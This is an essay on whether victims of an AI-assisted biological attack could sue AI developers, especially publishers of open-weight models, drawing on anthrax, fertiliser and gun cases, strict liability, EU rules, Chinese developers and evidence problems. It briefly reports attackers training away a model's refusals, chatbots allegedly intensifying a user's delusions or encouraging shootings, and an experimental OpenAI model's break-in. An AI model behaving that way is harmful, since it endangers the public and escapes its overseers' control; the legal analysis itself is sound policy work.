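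Section 449 of the same Restatement, which the Florida judges did not use, would help victims prove proximate cause. Under this section, someone else's crime does not release the defendant from liability if the likelihood of that crime is one of the dangers that make the defendant's conduct negligent. For example, a caretaker who leaves the keys to every flat in an unlocked lobby cannot escape a claim by blaming the burglar. The rule suits claims against AI developers well, since they need safeguards against biological misuse only because someone might commit that crime.

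*Stevens* did not establish that the laboratories were liable. The court left proximate cause to be decided at trial, but the government settled for $2.5 million in 2011 without admitting fault, so no trial took place. The dissenting judge would have limited the duty to people whom a laboratory should recognise as likely to be harmed, which would exclude most of the public. Courts in other states are free to adopt that view.

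### Fertiliser in terrorists' bombs

Terrorists bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, killing six people, and a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, killing 168. Both bombs allegedly contained commercial fertiliser. The Port Authority, which owned the World Trade Center, and victims in Oklahoma sued fertiliser manufacturers. The Port Authority alleged that the companies knew of earlier fertiliser bombs and could, at little extra cost, have made their products much harder to detonate. One method of doing this had been free for anyone to use since 1985, and several European governments already restricted the most dangerous kinds of fertiliser.

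Judges dismissed both suits before trial. In *Port Authority of New York and New Jersey v. Arcadian Corp.* (1999), the Third Circuit held that a company selling a raw material that is not itself dangerous has no duty to stop buyers from making something dangerous out of it. The fertiliser was safe for farmers to use and became explosive only after the terrorists altered it. The court also found the attack too unlikely for manufacturers to have anticipated. The Port Authority could point only to an accidental explosion some 50 years earlier, one American bombing almost 30 years earlier, and scattered attacks abroad.

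The Third Circuit judges followed the Oklahoma litigation on proximate cause. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives USA* (1996), the federal trial court in Oklahoma had applied a three-part test. A later act breaks the link between a company's conduct and the harm if it was independent of that conduct, sufficient to cause the harm by itself, and not reasonably foreseeable. The victims argued that selling the fertiliser had invited the crime. The judge answered that its availability may have made the bombing easier but did not prompt anyone to plan it. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 1998. According to Lexplug's *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives, USA, Inc*, a summary for law students, the court reasoned that few terrorists had succeeded with such bombs and that only a small number of people could carry out such a complex crime.

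Victims of the 1993 bombing also sued the Port Authority, because its own security advisers had warned that someone could drive a bomb into the public garage. In 2005 a jury found it 68% responsible for the attack. New York's highest court overturned that result in 2011 because the Port Authority had governmental immunity, not because the bombing was unforeseeable. The fertiliser manufacturers had received no such specific warning, and they did not control the garage.

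### Is a model more like anthrax or fertiliser?

An open-weight model resembles fertiliser in that most people use it lawfully, its maker cannot control it after release, and an attacker has to alter it or combine it with other things. In New York, the alteration alone might defeat the claim. The Third Circuit relied on *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice*, a 1980 decision by New York's highest court. A customer had altered a machine's safety guard, and the court refused to hold the manufacturer liable for an injury on the machine, however foreseeable the change was. Training away a model's refusals looks very similar to altering that guard. New Jersey's rule is better for victims because a manufacturer there can remain liable for an alteration that it could have foreseen and prevented.

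The fertiliser comparison is weaker on foreseeability. AI developers test their models for biological misuse, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and publish warnings about it. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that modern courts tend to let a third party's misuse block liability only when the defendant could not have foreseen it. They think public warnings from experts and AI companies make serious misuse easier to foresee. In this respect, AI developers are more like the Port Authority, whose own advisers had described the attack in advance.

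The appeals court's remark about complexity could also help victims of an AI-assisted attack. If a crime is hard to foresee because few people have the skill to commit it, a product that gives more people that skill makes the crime easier to foresee. The developer would cite the laboratory trial in which AI gave novices no clear advantage, which would be a reasonable defence for a model from 2025 but a weaker one for a model released since.

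Judge Hoeveler, who agreed with the result in the Port Authority case, warned that it rested largely on "a slender and temporal reed". He meant that new duties might arise in time as attacks occurred and companies failed to use available safeguards. After one AI-assisted biological attack, no developer could plausibly call the next one unforeseeable. The developer whose model enabled the first attack would have the best defence, which is a serious weakness in a rule meant to prevent even one catastrophe.

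*Stevens* fits most closely when a thief steals a closed model's weights, because the developer, like the laboratory, has failed to secure something dangerous. Publishing the weights makes theft unnecessary, so victims could argue that it is worse than poor security. But anthrax has few legitimate users, while an open-weight model may have millions, and a model cannot infect anyone unless an attacker also has materials, equipment and skill. The better comparison therefore depends on uplift. A court would have good reason to follow *Stevens* if the model gave the attacker a lot of help that was unavailable elsewhere, but the fertiliser cases would be more persuasive if it added little to a web search.

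The size of the disaster could make judges more or less likely to hold the developer liable. In Florida, a greater risk means a greater duty. Yet van der Merwe and colleagues point out that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they consider enormous or open-ended liability unfair or bad for society. They can do this by ruling that the company owed no duty, which keeps the case from reaching a jury.

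### What would count as reasonable care?

If the court recognised a duty, the victims would next have to prove that the developer had been careless. They could argue that it should have tested the model after training away its refusals, filtered dangerous biology out of the training data, released the model in stages, or kept the weights private. Filtering would be an obvious precaution to raise because it costs developers little. But the victims would also have to persuade the jury that filtering would probably have stopped this attack, which would be difficult if the attackers were a skilled group.

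Industry custom may not help plaintiffs much. Courts treat a company's failure to follow common safety practices as strong evidence of negligence, but OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss seems to have been unusual. A developer that skipped such a test could therefore say it did what its competitors did. Courts can still find a whole industry careless, though juries may hesitate to do so in a technical field.

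Legislation could make it easier for victims to hold a developer liable. California requires the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Victims would have a stronger case against a developer that ignored its own plan. Ramakrishnan notes that California's law includes a legislative finding that safety will depend partly on developers taking care in proportion to foreseeable risks. The finding does not make anyone liable, but victims' lawyers could cite it.

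Victims might find it hardest to show that publishing the weights at all was careless. Negligent entrustment law covers people who give something dangerous to someone they have reason to distrust, as when someone lends a car to a drunk friend. A developer that publishes weights gives them to everybody and has no specific reason to distrust the person who later commits the crime. Ramakrishnan nevertheless argues that negligence law is broad enough to cover open releases and careless entrustment of dangerous models, even when the model has no defect.

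He also proposes a rule that would let a jury infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction, such as a chatbot encouraging a user to commit suicide. That rule would probably not help the victims of a biological attack, because a model that gives dangerous help after an attacker has retrained it to do so has not malfunctioned.

### How gun makers escaped liability

Courts have decided far more cases about guns than about fertiliser or anthrax. Gun manufacturers and sellers know that some buyers will commit murder, yet judges have often refused to hold them responsible. In 2000 a Florida student shot and killed a teacher, and the teacher's widow sued the gun's distributor. The jury found in her favour, but the trial judge overturned the verdict. Florida's District Court of Appeal agreed with the judge, holding that the distributor had no duty to take reasonable care in distributing a gun that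 was not defective.

That was in 2005, three years before Florida's highest court decided *Stevens*. The two rulings may be consistent because the distributor sold a lawful product in the ordinary way, while the laboratories allegedly let a criminal take something nobody should have been able to get. An open-weight developer would argue that it resembles the gun distributor. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect that states could disagree about liability for AI misuse, as they have about gun makers' liability for mass shootings.

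In 2005, Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most suits against gun manufacturers and dealers over crimes that other people commit with their products. Under two of its several exceptions, victims can sue a seller who supplies a gun to someone likely to misuse it, or a company that causes the harm by knowingly breaking a law on the sale or marketing of guns. Families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School used the marketing exception to sue Remington, which made the rifle, and Remington's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022.

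Mexico relied on the exception for companies that break the law when it sued several American gun manufacturers. It alleged that they had helped dealers sell guns illegally to traffickers who supplied drug cartels. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Mexico, holding that a manufacturer does not aid a crime merely by knowing that some dealers break the law and failing to stop them. The manufacturer must take part in the crime and want it to succeed.

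A claim that an AI developer aided an attacker by publishing model weights would almost certainly fail, because the developer does not want the attack to happen. Victims could instead sue for negligence. A 2005 law largely bars such suits against the gun industry, but Congress has passed no comparable law for AI developers. Still, that law and the cap on airlines' liability after September 11 show that an industry facing ruinous lawsuits may persuade Congress to stop them.

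### Should victims have to prove carelessness?

Under strict liability, victims would not have to show that the developer did anything wrong. Courts rarely impose it on sellers of dangerous products, reasoning that the danger has to come from the activity itself. Blasting can injure people nearby even when it is done correctly, while selling a gun injures nobody until someone fires it. Ramakrishnan cites a 1985 Oregon decision, *Burkett v. Freedom Arms*, and the more recent Restatement (Third) for this distinction.

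The newer Restatement also rules out strict liability for any activity in common use. As more companies build models with dangerous abilities, the activity will become harder to call uncommon, which weakens the legal argument for strict liability.

Weil wants courts or legislatures to make an exception for abnormally dangerous AI. Under negligence law, victims have to name a precaution that the developer should have taken, but the technology is so new that nobody may know of one that would have worked. The developer would then pay nothing for a risk it chose to impose on the public. If it had to pay regardless, it would have a reason to develop better precautions and to consider whether to publish the model at all.

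Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm they cause, though they receive only part of the benefit. A hypothetical release might earn the developer $10 million, give other people $90 million in benefits and cause $20 million in expected harm. Society would gain $80 million, but a developer that had to pay for the harm would lose $10 million, so it would not release the model. Under negligence law, the developer could release the model without paying for the harm if the court agreed that the release was reasonable and that the developer had taken proper care.

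The objection also applies to individual abilities. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal cryptocurrency. He doubts that any court would make the developer pay for the theft just because its model taught programming well. If courts did, developers would make their models refuse many harmless questions.

Weil and Shavell's answer is to keep strict liability and have the government subsidise activities that benefit outsiders. In theory, this gives developers the right incentives both to prevent harm and to provide benefits. But as Ramakrishnan points out, even a generously subsidised developer would want to remove any particular model ability that might get it sued. The government would have to subsidise specific abilities in specific circumstances, and it is hard to imagine an agency doing that well.

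Weil's proposal is more convincing if it covers only the most dangerous abilities. Ramakrishnan accepts that designing new pathogens could plausibly count as abnormally dangerous, though he thinks courts would struggle to draw the line in other fields. In cybersecurity, for instance, the ability to find software flaws helps defenders as well as attackers. The line is easier to draw for biological weapons, which developers and governments already treat as a separate category of risk. Defenders also cannot protect a population from a new disease as quickly as they can repair software. A strict liability law limited to biological catastrophes would discourage far fewer useful releases than a general one, though victims would still have to prove that the model caused their injuries.

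Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, argued in 2024 that the law should hold companies liable for particular applications and leave the underlying models alone. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. If motor manufacturers were liable for every harmful use, he wrote, they would stop making motors or make them too weak to be useful.

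The rule on raw materials in the Port Authority case gives Ng some support. But his distinction assumes that another company stands between the model and the harm and can take responsibility for the application. When an attacker runs an open-weight model at home, there is no such company. Motor manufacturers also do not test whether their motors would help someone build a bomb. Ramakrishnan calls complete immunity for misuse indefensible, although he leaves open how much liability there should be.

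### The first lawsuits over violence

Courts have begun to hear claims that chatbots contributed to deaths. Most concern suicide, but *First County Bank v. OpenAI* concerns a killing. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). His own estate sued separately, alleging in a complaint quoted by Courthouse News that the deaths would not have happened "but for" his relationship with ChatGPT.

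Neither suit has produced a ruling on whether OpenAI is responsible. A February 2026 order in the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the mother's case among those the state courts are to handle together. In April a federal judge refused to pause the son's case while the state courts dealt with hers, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The judge doubted that the state litigation would resolve every issue, since one suit is about a murder and the other about a suicide.

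In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people, most of them at a school, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June over violent content but had not told the police. Families of the victims have sued the company, alleging that it should have. These claims, like the Soelberg ones, do not appear to have reached a jury.

Because the Tumbler Ridge families blame OpenAI partly for failing to act, they face the problem that the Florida judges avoided in *Stevens*, and they may need to show that OpenAI's knowledge of the danger created a special responsibility. Victims of an attack that used an open-weight model would not have this difficulty, since publishing weights is plainly an act. But they would lack the evidence that makes the Tumbler Ridge claims serious, which is that OpenAI knew about the user because it could read what the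 user wrote. A developer that has published its weights can truthfully say that it knew nothing about the attacker.

A court can do more about the misuse of a closed model than an open-weight one. In San Francisco, a woman who feared an attack by her former partner sued OpenAI to keep him off ChatGPT. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. No judge could order an open-weight developer to block someone who runs the model on his own computer, or to hand over his chat logs.

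The suicide cases have advanced a little further. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company over her son's death, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. In January 2026, the company and Google agreed to settle that case and four related ones. The ruling suggests that courts will not dismiss every claim against an AI developer at the outset. It is weak evidence of how they would treat claims over a biological attack, because the mother sued over what the company's own product said to a vulnerable child, and no third party had used the product to commit a crime.

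Developers can also argue that the First Amendment protects them. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces wrongful death suit over teen's suicide after ChatGPT conversations* (2025) describes the status of AI outputs as a new legal question. The judge in *Garcia* was not prepared, at that early stage, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. An open-weight developer could add that publishing weights is itself speech, as some courts have held for computer source code. The First Amendment does not protect everyone who publishes instructions for crime. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But that publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help murderers, and an AI developer would not make a similar concession.

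### What a developer can predict

A few points are reasonably settled. AI developers are subject to ordinary negligence law and have no federal protection from lawsuits like the gun industry's. Under current law, victims are unlikely to win a strict liability claim over a published model. An attacker's crime does not automatically defeat a claim against the company that made the crime possible, though it did in the fertiliser cases.

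Whether a claim over a biological attack would succeed is still uncertain. It would have a fair chance of surviving a motion to dismiss in a state that follows the reasoning in *Stevens*, but a poor chance in a state that treats retraining a model like altering a machine's safety guard. The developer cannot choose where an attacker will strike, so it cannot know in advance which state's law will apply. In Shavell's terms, q, the chance that a successful claim follows the harm, is well below one but not negligible. That chance is probably enough to make a careful company pay for cheap precautions such as testing and filtering, but it is much less likely to make the company give up a valuable release.

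## Does the law reach a model that is free or made abroad?

A developer that gives its model away can still face a negligence claim, because the duty to take reasonable care applies whether or not it charges. Product liability can spare victims from having to prove carelessness, but it covers only companies that sell products or distribute them commercially, and open-weight developers usually charge nothing for the weights. Courts have reasonable ways of dealing with free products, but they can do much less about a foreign developer with little property in the victims' country. Many of the best open-weight models come from China.

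### When a free release counts as business

Under the Restatement (Third), the newer summary of American tort law, a company that gives a product away to promote some other business is still a commercial distributor. A cosmetics firm that hands out shampoo samples could therefore be liable if the shampoo burned people.

Ramakrishnan applies this rule to two developers of open-weight models. One publishes its weights to gain a commercial advantage, so its release is arguably a commercial distribution, though he does not consider this certain. Product liability almost certainly does not apply to the other, which has no such motive.

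The commercial motive he has in mind is "commoditizing the complement", which means making one thing cheap so that people buy more of whatever goes with it. A chip maker might give away a model because people need chips to run it. Most leading open-weight developers would struggle to deny such a motive. Alibaba sells cloud computing, and OpenAI and Z.AI charge customers for using models on their own services. A university laboratory that publishes a model for other researchers could deny it much more convincingly.

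### Whether a model is a product

A commercial release matters only if a model is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the 2025 case about a boy's suicide, the judge let the product liability claims go ahead. She treated the chatbot app as a product for the mother's complaints about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for complaints about the ideas and expressions in its conversations. Courts have long made a similar distinction for books and video games, whose contents they generally refuse to treat as products.

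An open-weight developer publishes a file of numbers, often without an app. Victims of a biological attack would do better to argue that the model's design lacked safeguards than that it gave the attacker dangerous information. *Garcia* is also weak authority because it was an early ruling by one trial judge. Other courts have disagreed about whether ordinary software is a product. Ramakrishnan cites a 2025 Missouri appeals decision that treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product, and conflicting California rulings on social media.

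The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would make every AI system a product under federal law. It defines developers to include anyone who designs or produces a system for personal or commercial use, so releasing a model for free would not exempt its developer. Developers would be strictly liable for harm from a defective system that was unreasonably dangerous when someone used or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way.

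The bill would excuse a developer from strict liability for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification". A change qualifies only if the developer neither authorised it nor could reasonably have anticipated it. Open-weight developers expect people to fine-tune their models, and OpenAI tried removing gpt-oss's refusals itself before release. A developer would therefore have a weak defence if an attacker had trained away its model's refusals. This is much better for victims than the New York rule that protected a manufacturer when a customer had altered a machine's safety guard.

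### Why a working model is hard to call defective

Victims would still have to show that the model was defective. Under California's standard jury instructions on design defects, jurors weigh the benefits of a product's design against its risks and consider whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. The test works well for a car with a badly placed fuel tank, because the manufacturer could have put the tank somewhere else.

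A design-defect claim works badly if the complaint is that the developer should have kept the weights private, because a closed version of the model would have the same design and differ only in how it was distributed. Ramakrishnan argues that courts should instead ask whether the developer took enough care in releasing a model that had nothing wrong with it, given its abilities and the likelihood of misuse. Courts can occasionally find a product's design defective even when no better design was possible, but they generally do so only if the product has very little social value, which would not be true of a model that helps millions of people write software.

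Some complaints do fit the test. Victims could argue that a model trained on data filtered to remove dangerous biology would have been a safer design. The U.S. Senate bill would help them make this argument, because it defines design to include the choice of training data, testing and fine-tuning. It would not help them much in challenging the decision to publish, since they would usually still need to identify a reasonable alternative design.

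In some states, jurors can also consider whether a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. That test can work against bystanders. In the litigation over the Oklahoma City bombing, the appeals court rejected a product claim partly because the victims could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. A biologist may likewise be satisfied with a model that answers every question about viruses. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence law because it focuses on everyone a release might foreseeably injure.

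### Whether generosity should be a defence

Many people who work on open-source software assume that those who give code away should not be liable for its faults. Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado, disagrees. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi (2026) traces the assumption to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that once shielded charities from lawsuits. He argues that people who give away AI models should have to take care like anyone else, because a dangerous model is no safer when it is free.

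In an earlier paper, *Tainted Source Code*, Choi (2025) compares donated software with donated food and blood, which can make people ill whether or not they paid for them. American law generally holds food donors liable only for gross negligence, meaning extreme carelessness. For blood, some states apply ordinary negligence and others apply the professional standard used for doctors. Choi would hold people who donate code to a standard of either gross or professional negligence, and says the same principles extend to open-weight models. He would exempt genuine academic publication, but not the distribution of code that is ready to run.

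The main objection to applying product liability to free models is that it could also reach hobbyists. Product liability can apply to everyone in the chain of distribution, including people who did not create the defect. Ramakrishnan imagines a hobbyist who downloads a free model, builds it into an application and puts it online. If the law treated the original free release as product distribution despite its lack of a commercial motive, it would be hard to explain why the hobbyist's release was different. The hobbyist could then be liable for a fault they had no realistic chance of finding.

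Even a hobbyist who won in court might be unable to afford the lawyers. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Untangling AI Openness*, warn that broad liability could drive out community projects and leave the field to a few large firms.

This objection is strong for people who build small things with other people's models, but weak for the companies that train the most capable ones, because they can afford safety tests and lawyers. Legislators could protect hobbyists by limiting any new liability to developers above a certain size. The objection is also weak for someone who removes a powerful model's refusals and publishes the result. That person has created the danger, so it would be fair to hold them liable for gross negligence, even if they are an unpaid volunteer.

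### Licences and people who never agreed to them

Nearly every software licence states that the software comes "as is" and that its developer accepts no liability. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, notes that manufacturers of physical goods once relied on similar disclaimers, until courts stopped enforcing them. Software disclaimers still protect developers fairly well against claims by customers. The essay proposes replacing lawsuits for most harms with contracts between AI companies and their customers, but accepts that this would not suit a catastrophe such as a pandemic.

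A licence is a contract, so it binds only the people who agree to it. Someone infected in a biological attack never accepted the model's licence, so its disclaimer of liability doesn't affect their claim. The attacker may have accepted the licence, but a terrorist's promise to cover the developer's losses is worthless. A clause that forbids weapons work could even help the victims, because it is evidence that the developer foresaw the danger.

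The economic loss rule protects developers better than a licence does. Nobel and colleagues explain that under this rule, tort law generally gives no compensation for purely financial harm. People who fell ill in an attack and the families of those who died could sue, but a restaurant that went bankrupt because its customers stayed at home usually could not. Much of the cost of a large outbreak would be purely financial, so a developer that lost every lawsuit might still pay for only part of the damage it helped cause.

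Nobel and colleagues also suggest that publishing weights may carry the least legal risk of any form of openness, although it is the hardest to reverse. A developer can argue that it had given up control and could not have prevented what followed. This argument seems weaker when people have been physically injured, because the victims would be complaining that the developer gave up control. The Florida court in *Stevens* did not accept the fact that the anthrax had left the laboratories as an excuse.

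### The new European rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product. Victims must prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This exclusion is meant to avoid hampering innovation or research, according to a passage in the preamble that Choi quotes. If a company builds a volunteer's free software into a product it sells, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for defects in that software. This answers part of the hobbyist objection, because the company that profits from the software also bears the risk.

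A leading developer that gives away its weights and sells access to the same model would struggle to use the directive's open-source exclusion, because the directive treats supplying software for a price, or in most cases for personal data, as a commercial activity. The preamble does not specifically address free releases meant to attract paying customers, and courts have yet to interpret the new wording. Some open-weight models might also not qualify as open source, because their licences restrict how people may use them.

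Even without the exclusion, victims of a biological attack might struggle to prove a defect. A product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect, taking account of its reasonably foreseeable use. Under the preamble, that use includes misuse only if it is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", and using a model for mass murder is plainly unreasonable. If victims did prove a defect, the manufacturer could not reduce its liability by blaming a third party who had also contributed to the harm, or exclude it by contract.

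The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims who sued for negligence. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so negligence claims still depend on each member state's law. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, sees both directives as signs that governments recognise how hard it is for people harmed by AI to prove their case, but notes that most of the debate about AI liability does not extend beyond national borders.

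### Suing a developer in China

Hall writes in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in August 2026 were open-weight models from China. If an attacker used one of them against an American city, the victims would have to bring a foreign company before an American court and then collect damages from it.

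A state court can hear a case against a foreign company only if the company has deliberately done business in that state or aimed its activity there. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a New Jersey worker lost four fingers in a British-made machine. The Supreme Court ruled that he could not sue the manufacturer in New Jersey, even though it had sold its machines in the United States through a distributor. A Chinese developer that only posts weights on a website available worldwide could similarly argue that it had not targeted the victims' state. That argument would be weaker if the company also sold services to customers there.

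Congress could make jurisdiction easier to establish. In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution lets federal courts hear more cases against foreign defendants than state courts can. The U.S. Senate bill would let victims bring AI claims under federal law and would require foreign AI providers to register an agent.

An agent in the United States could also make it easier to serve a foreign developer with the legal papers that start a case. China belongs to a treaty on serving papers abroad but does not accept them by post. The papers must go through its justice ministry, which can take many months, and the treaty lets a government refuse service that it believes would harm its sovereignty or security. American judges sometimes allow service by email instead, though they disagree about whether the treaty permits this for defendants in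 China.

A company that ignores the case will probably lose it by default, but the victims then have to find assets to seize. The United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's judgments. Chinese courts have enforced some American commercial judgments since 2017, but they can refuse if they think enforcement would damage China's sovereignty, security or public interest. They might well refuse to enforce a huge award against one of the country's leading AI companies. The victims could sue in China instead, where the company's money is, but they would face the same political obstacle.

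Missouri's lawsuit over COVID-19 is an extreme example of how little a judgment can be worth. The state sued China and several Chinese institutions in 2020. An appeals court allowed only the claim that the defendants had hoarded masks and other protective equipment to continue. The defendants did not appear at the trial, and in March 2025 a federal judge ordered them to pay about $24.5 billion, three times the state's estimated loss, because antitrust law triples damages. China said it would not recognise the judgment.

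Missouri promised to seize Chinese property, including farmland. But American law protects most property that a foreign government owns unless that government uses it for business in the United States, and courts usually treat state-owned companies as separate from the state. In December 2025, Missouri's attorney general announced that the Wuhan city government and two Chinese research institutions had sued the state in a Chinese court for about $50 billion.

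Private AI developers do not have a government's immunity, so an award against one would be easier to collect if it had assets in the United States. Alibaba, for example, operates data centres there. A smaller company that publishes weights from China and earns its money at home may have almost no American assets, so A, the most an American court could make it pay, may be close to zero even if the company is rich.

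A court can put more pressure on a foreign company by threatening its future business than by seizing its property. Taishan Gypsum, a Chinese manufacturer, made plasterboard that gave off sulphurous gases in American homes. It withdrew from the resulting lawsuits after losing an appeal, and in 2014 a federal judge barred the company and its affiliates from doing business in the United States until it returned. Taishan came back to court, and in 2019 agreed to pay $248 million to settle claims by thousands of homeowners. A Chinese AI company that hopes to sell to Americans has a similar reason to cooperate, although it might decide that leaving the market is cheaper than paying for a catastrophe.

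### Anonymous modifiers and the sites that host them

Websites where people share code do not require real names, so the person who removed a model's refusals may be impossible to identify, let alone sue. Choi describes how someone using the name "Jia Tan" spent more than two years gaining the trust of the volunteer who maintained XZ Utils, a free program that runs on hundreds of millions of computers. In February 2024, this person added code to the program that would have let attackers break into computers running it. Another volunteer noticed the code by luck before it spread widely. Security researchers suspect that a hacking group invented "Jia Tan".

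Hosting sites are easier to find and have more money. Choi would require them to take reasonable care, for example by verifying uploaders' identities and scanning their code for known weaknesses. A site for AI models could likewise check who uploads a modified model and remove versions advertised as having no refusals. People could still publish elsewhere, including abroad.

Nobel and colleagues suggest that courts could hold hosts liable for misuse they could have foreseen and prevented. They add that such liability might discourage companies from providing a service that many people need. A host would rely on Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from most liability for what their users post. Whether the law covers model weights is unsettled.

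Cloud companies that run models for customers have more control than sites that only offer downloads. Under the U.S. Senate bill, whoever operates an AI system can be held liable in the developer's place if the developer is bankrupt or outside the court's jurisdiction. An American cloud company that offered a Chinese model would then be responsible for its defects. This would help a customer's patients or clients if the model injured them, but not the victims of an attacker who downloaded the weights and ran the model himself, because the attacker would be the operator.

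### Whether strict liability would push releases abroad

Opponents of strict liability worry that it would only move open-weight releases to other countries. An American company would be more likely to stop publishing its best weights than to publish them through a foreign subsidiary. The subsidiary would not easily protect it from liability, since the company that trained the model would still have its staff and money in the United States. Users who wanted an open-weight model would then turn to a foreign one.

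There is little direct evidence of how large this effect would be. Liability drove American companies out of making vaccines and small planes, but those cases do not show that foreign companies took their place. Chinese open-weight models became popular without a strict American liability law to help them, so their success is not evidence that liability moves releases abroad.

There is better evidence that users switch when American models are restricted. Hall reports that Hugging Face first tried to use commercial American models to investigate a break-in by an experimental OpenAI model this summer. When those models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall he doubted that restrictions on American developers would stop malicious users elsewhere from getting comparable models.

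Stoica's point is strongest when the best open-weight model is already foreign. By Raschka's measure, Moonshot's best model is ahead of Amazon's. If fear of lawsuits had stopped Amazon from publishing its weights, an attacker could have downloaded the stronger Chinese model instead. American liability reduces the danger more when an American company is about to publish a model that is better than any already available or unusually good at biology.

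Holding American companies liable for the Chinese models they sell access to could have some influence on developers in China. A cloud company that might have to pay for a model's defects would want proof that the developer had tested the model and filtered its training data. Developers who wanted American customers would then have a reason to take those precautions before publishing. But developers who did not care about American customers could ignore this pressure, and an attacker could choose one of their models.

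## Could victims prove which model was used?

A developer owes nothing unless the victims show that its model helped cause the attack, even if American courts can reach it and it has plenty of money. Lawyers call this requirement factual causation. It is separate from proximate cause, which concerns how closely the harm was connected to the developer's conduct.

Victims would have to prove that a person caused the outbreak, that this person used an AI model, and that the model came from the developer they are suing. They would also have to prove that the attack would not have happened without the model, and that more care by the developer would have prevented it. In a civil court, they would only have to show that each of these is more likely than not, a much lower standard than in a criminal trial. Even that standard could be too high if the attacker ran the model on a private computer.

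### Finding the attacker

The Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) describes a seven-year investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters, with more than 600,000 investigator hours and over 10,000 interviews on six continents. It took this much work even though the case was in some ways easy. The attacker enclosed threatening notes, so investigators soon knew they were dealing with a crime, and the anthrax belonged to a known laboratory strain.

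In 2007, investigators traced the anthrax to a single flask at an Army laboratory, using genetic tests that scientists had to develop first. By then Steven Hatfill, a scientist, had spent years under public suspicion. The finding cleared him, because he had never had access to the flask. Bruce Ivins, the researcher who kept it, killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, concluding that Ivins had acted alone.

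The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) re-examined the genetic comparisons, including a disputed sample that Ivins had submitted. *Science review casts doubt on 2001 anthrax case* (Sheridan, 2011) reports that the reviewers concluded the available science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. GAO's *Anthrax* (2014), a review by Congress's audit office, criticised the FBI for not measuring the uncertainty in its genetic evidence, but took no position on who was guilty.

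A civil court might have found the link to the flask more likely than not. But the widow of Robert Stevens, the first victim to die, did not receive a settlement until 2011, ten years after his death. Victims may also be unable to see some of the government's best evidence. The published summary of the anthrax investigation left out material from the grand jury and sealed court orders.

An attack with a contagious disease could be harder to trace, because the disease might spread widely before anyone suspected a crime. Knowing which model the attacker used would not narrow the search much, because anyone can download an open-weight model, while only a few people had access to the flask.

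### What a closed service records

If the attacker used a closed model, the developer may have the account details, the requests and the model's answers. It may also have employees' messages about whether the user was dangerous, and all of this can become evidence.

The lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting show how useful chat records are. *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that teachers, students and a principal filed new claims in September 2026, based on the suspect's messages to ChatGPT. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this. The dispute is about what OpenAI knew and what it should have done.

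The same is true of a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

Victims of an attack that used an open-weight model might be unable to prove which model the attacker used. Police might find the model's weights, and perhaps saved conversations, on the attacker's computer, but the attacker could have erased or encrypted everything. A copy of the weights alone would show that the attacker had the model, but not that it helped. Download records would be little help if millions of people had downloaded the model. If the attacker used a version that a stranger had altered and republished, the victims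 would also have to prove who developed the original model.

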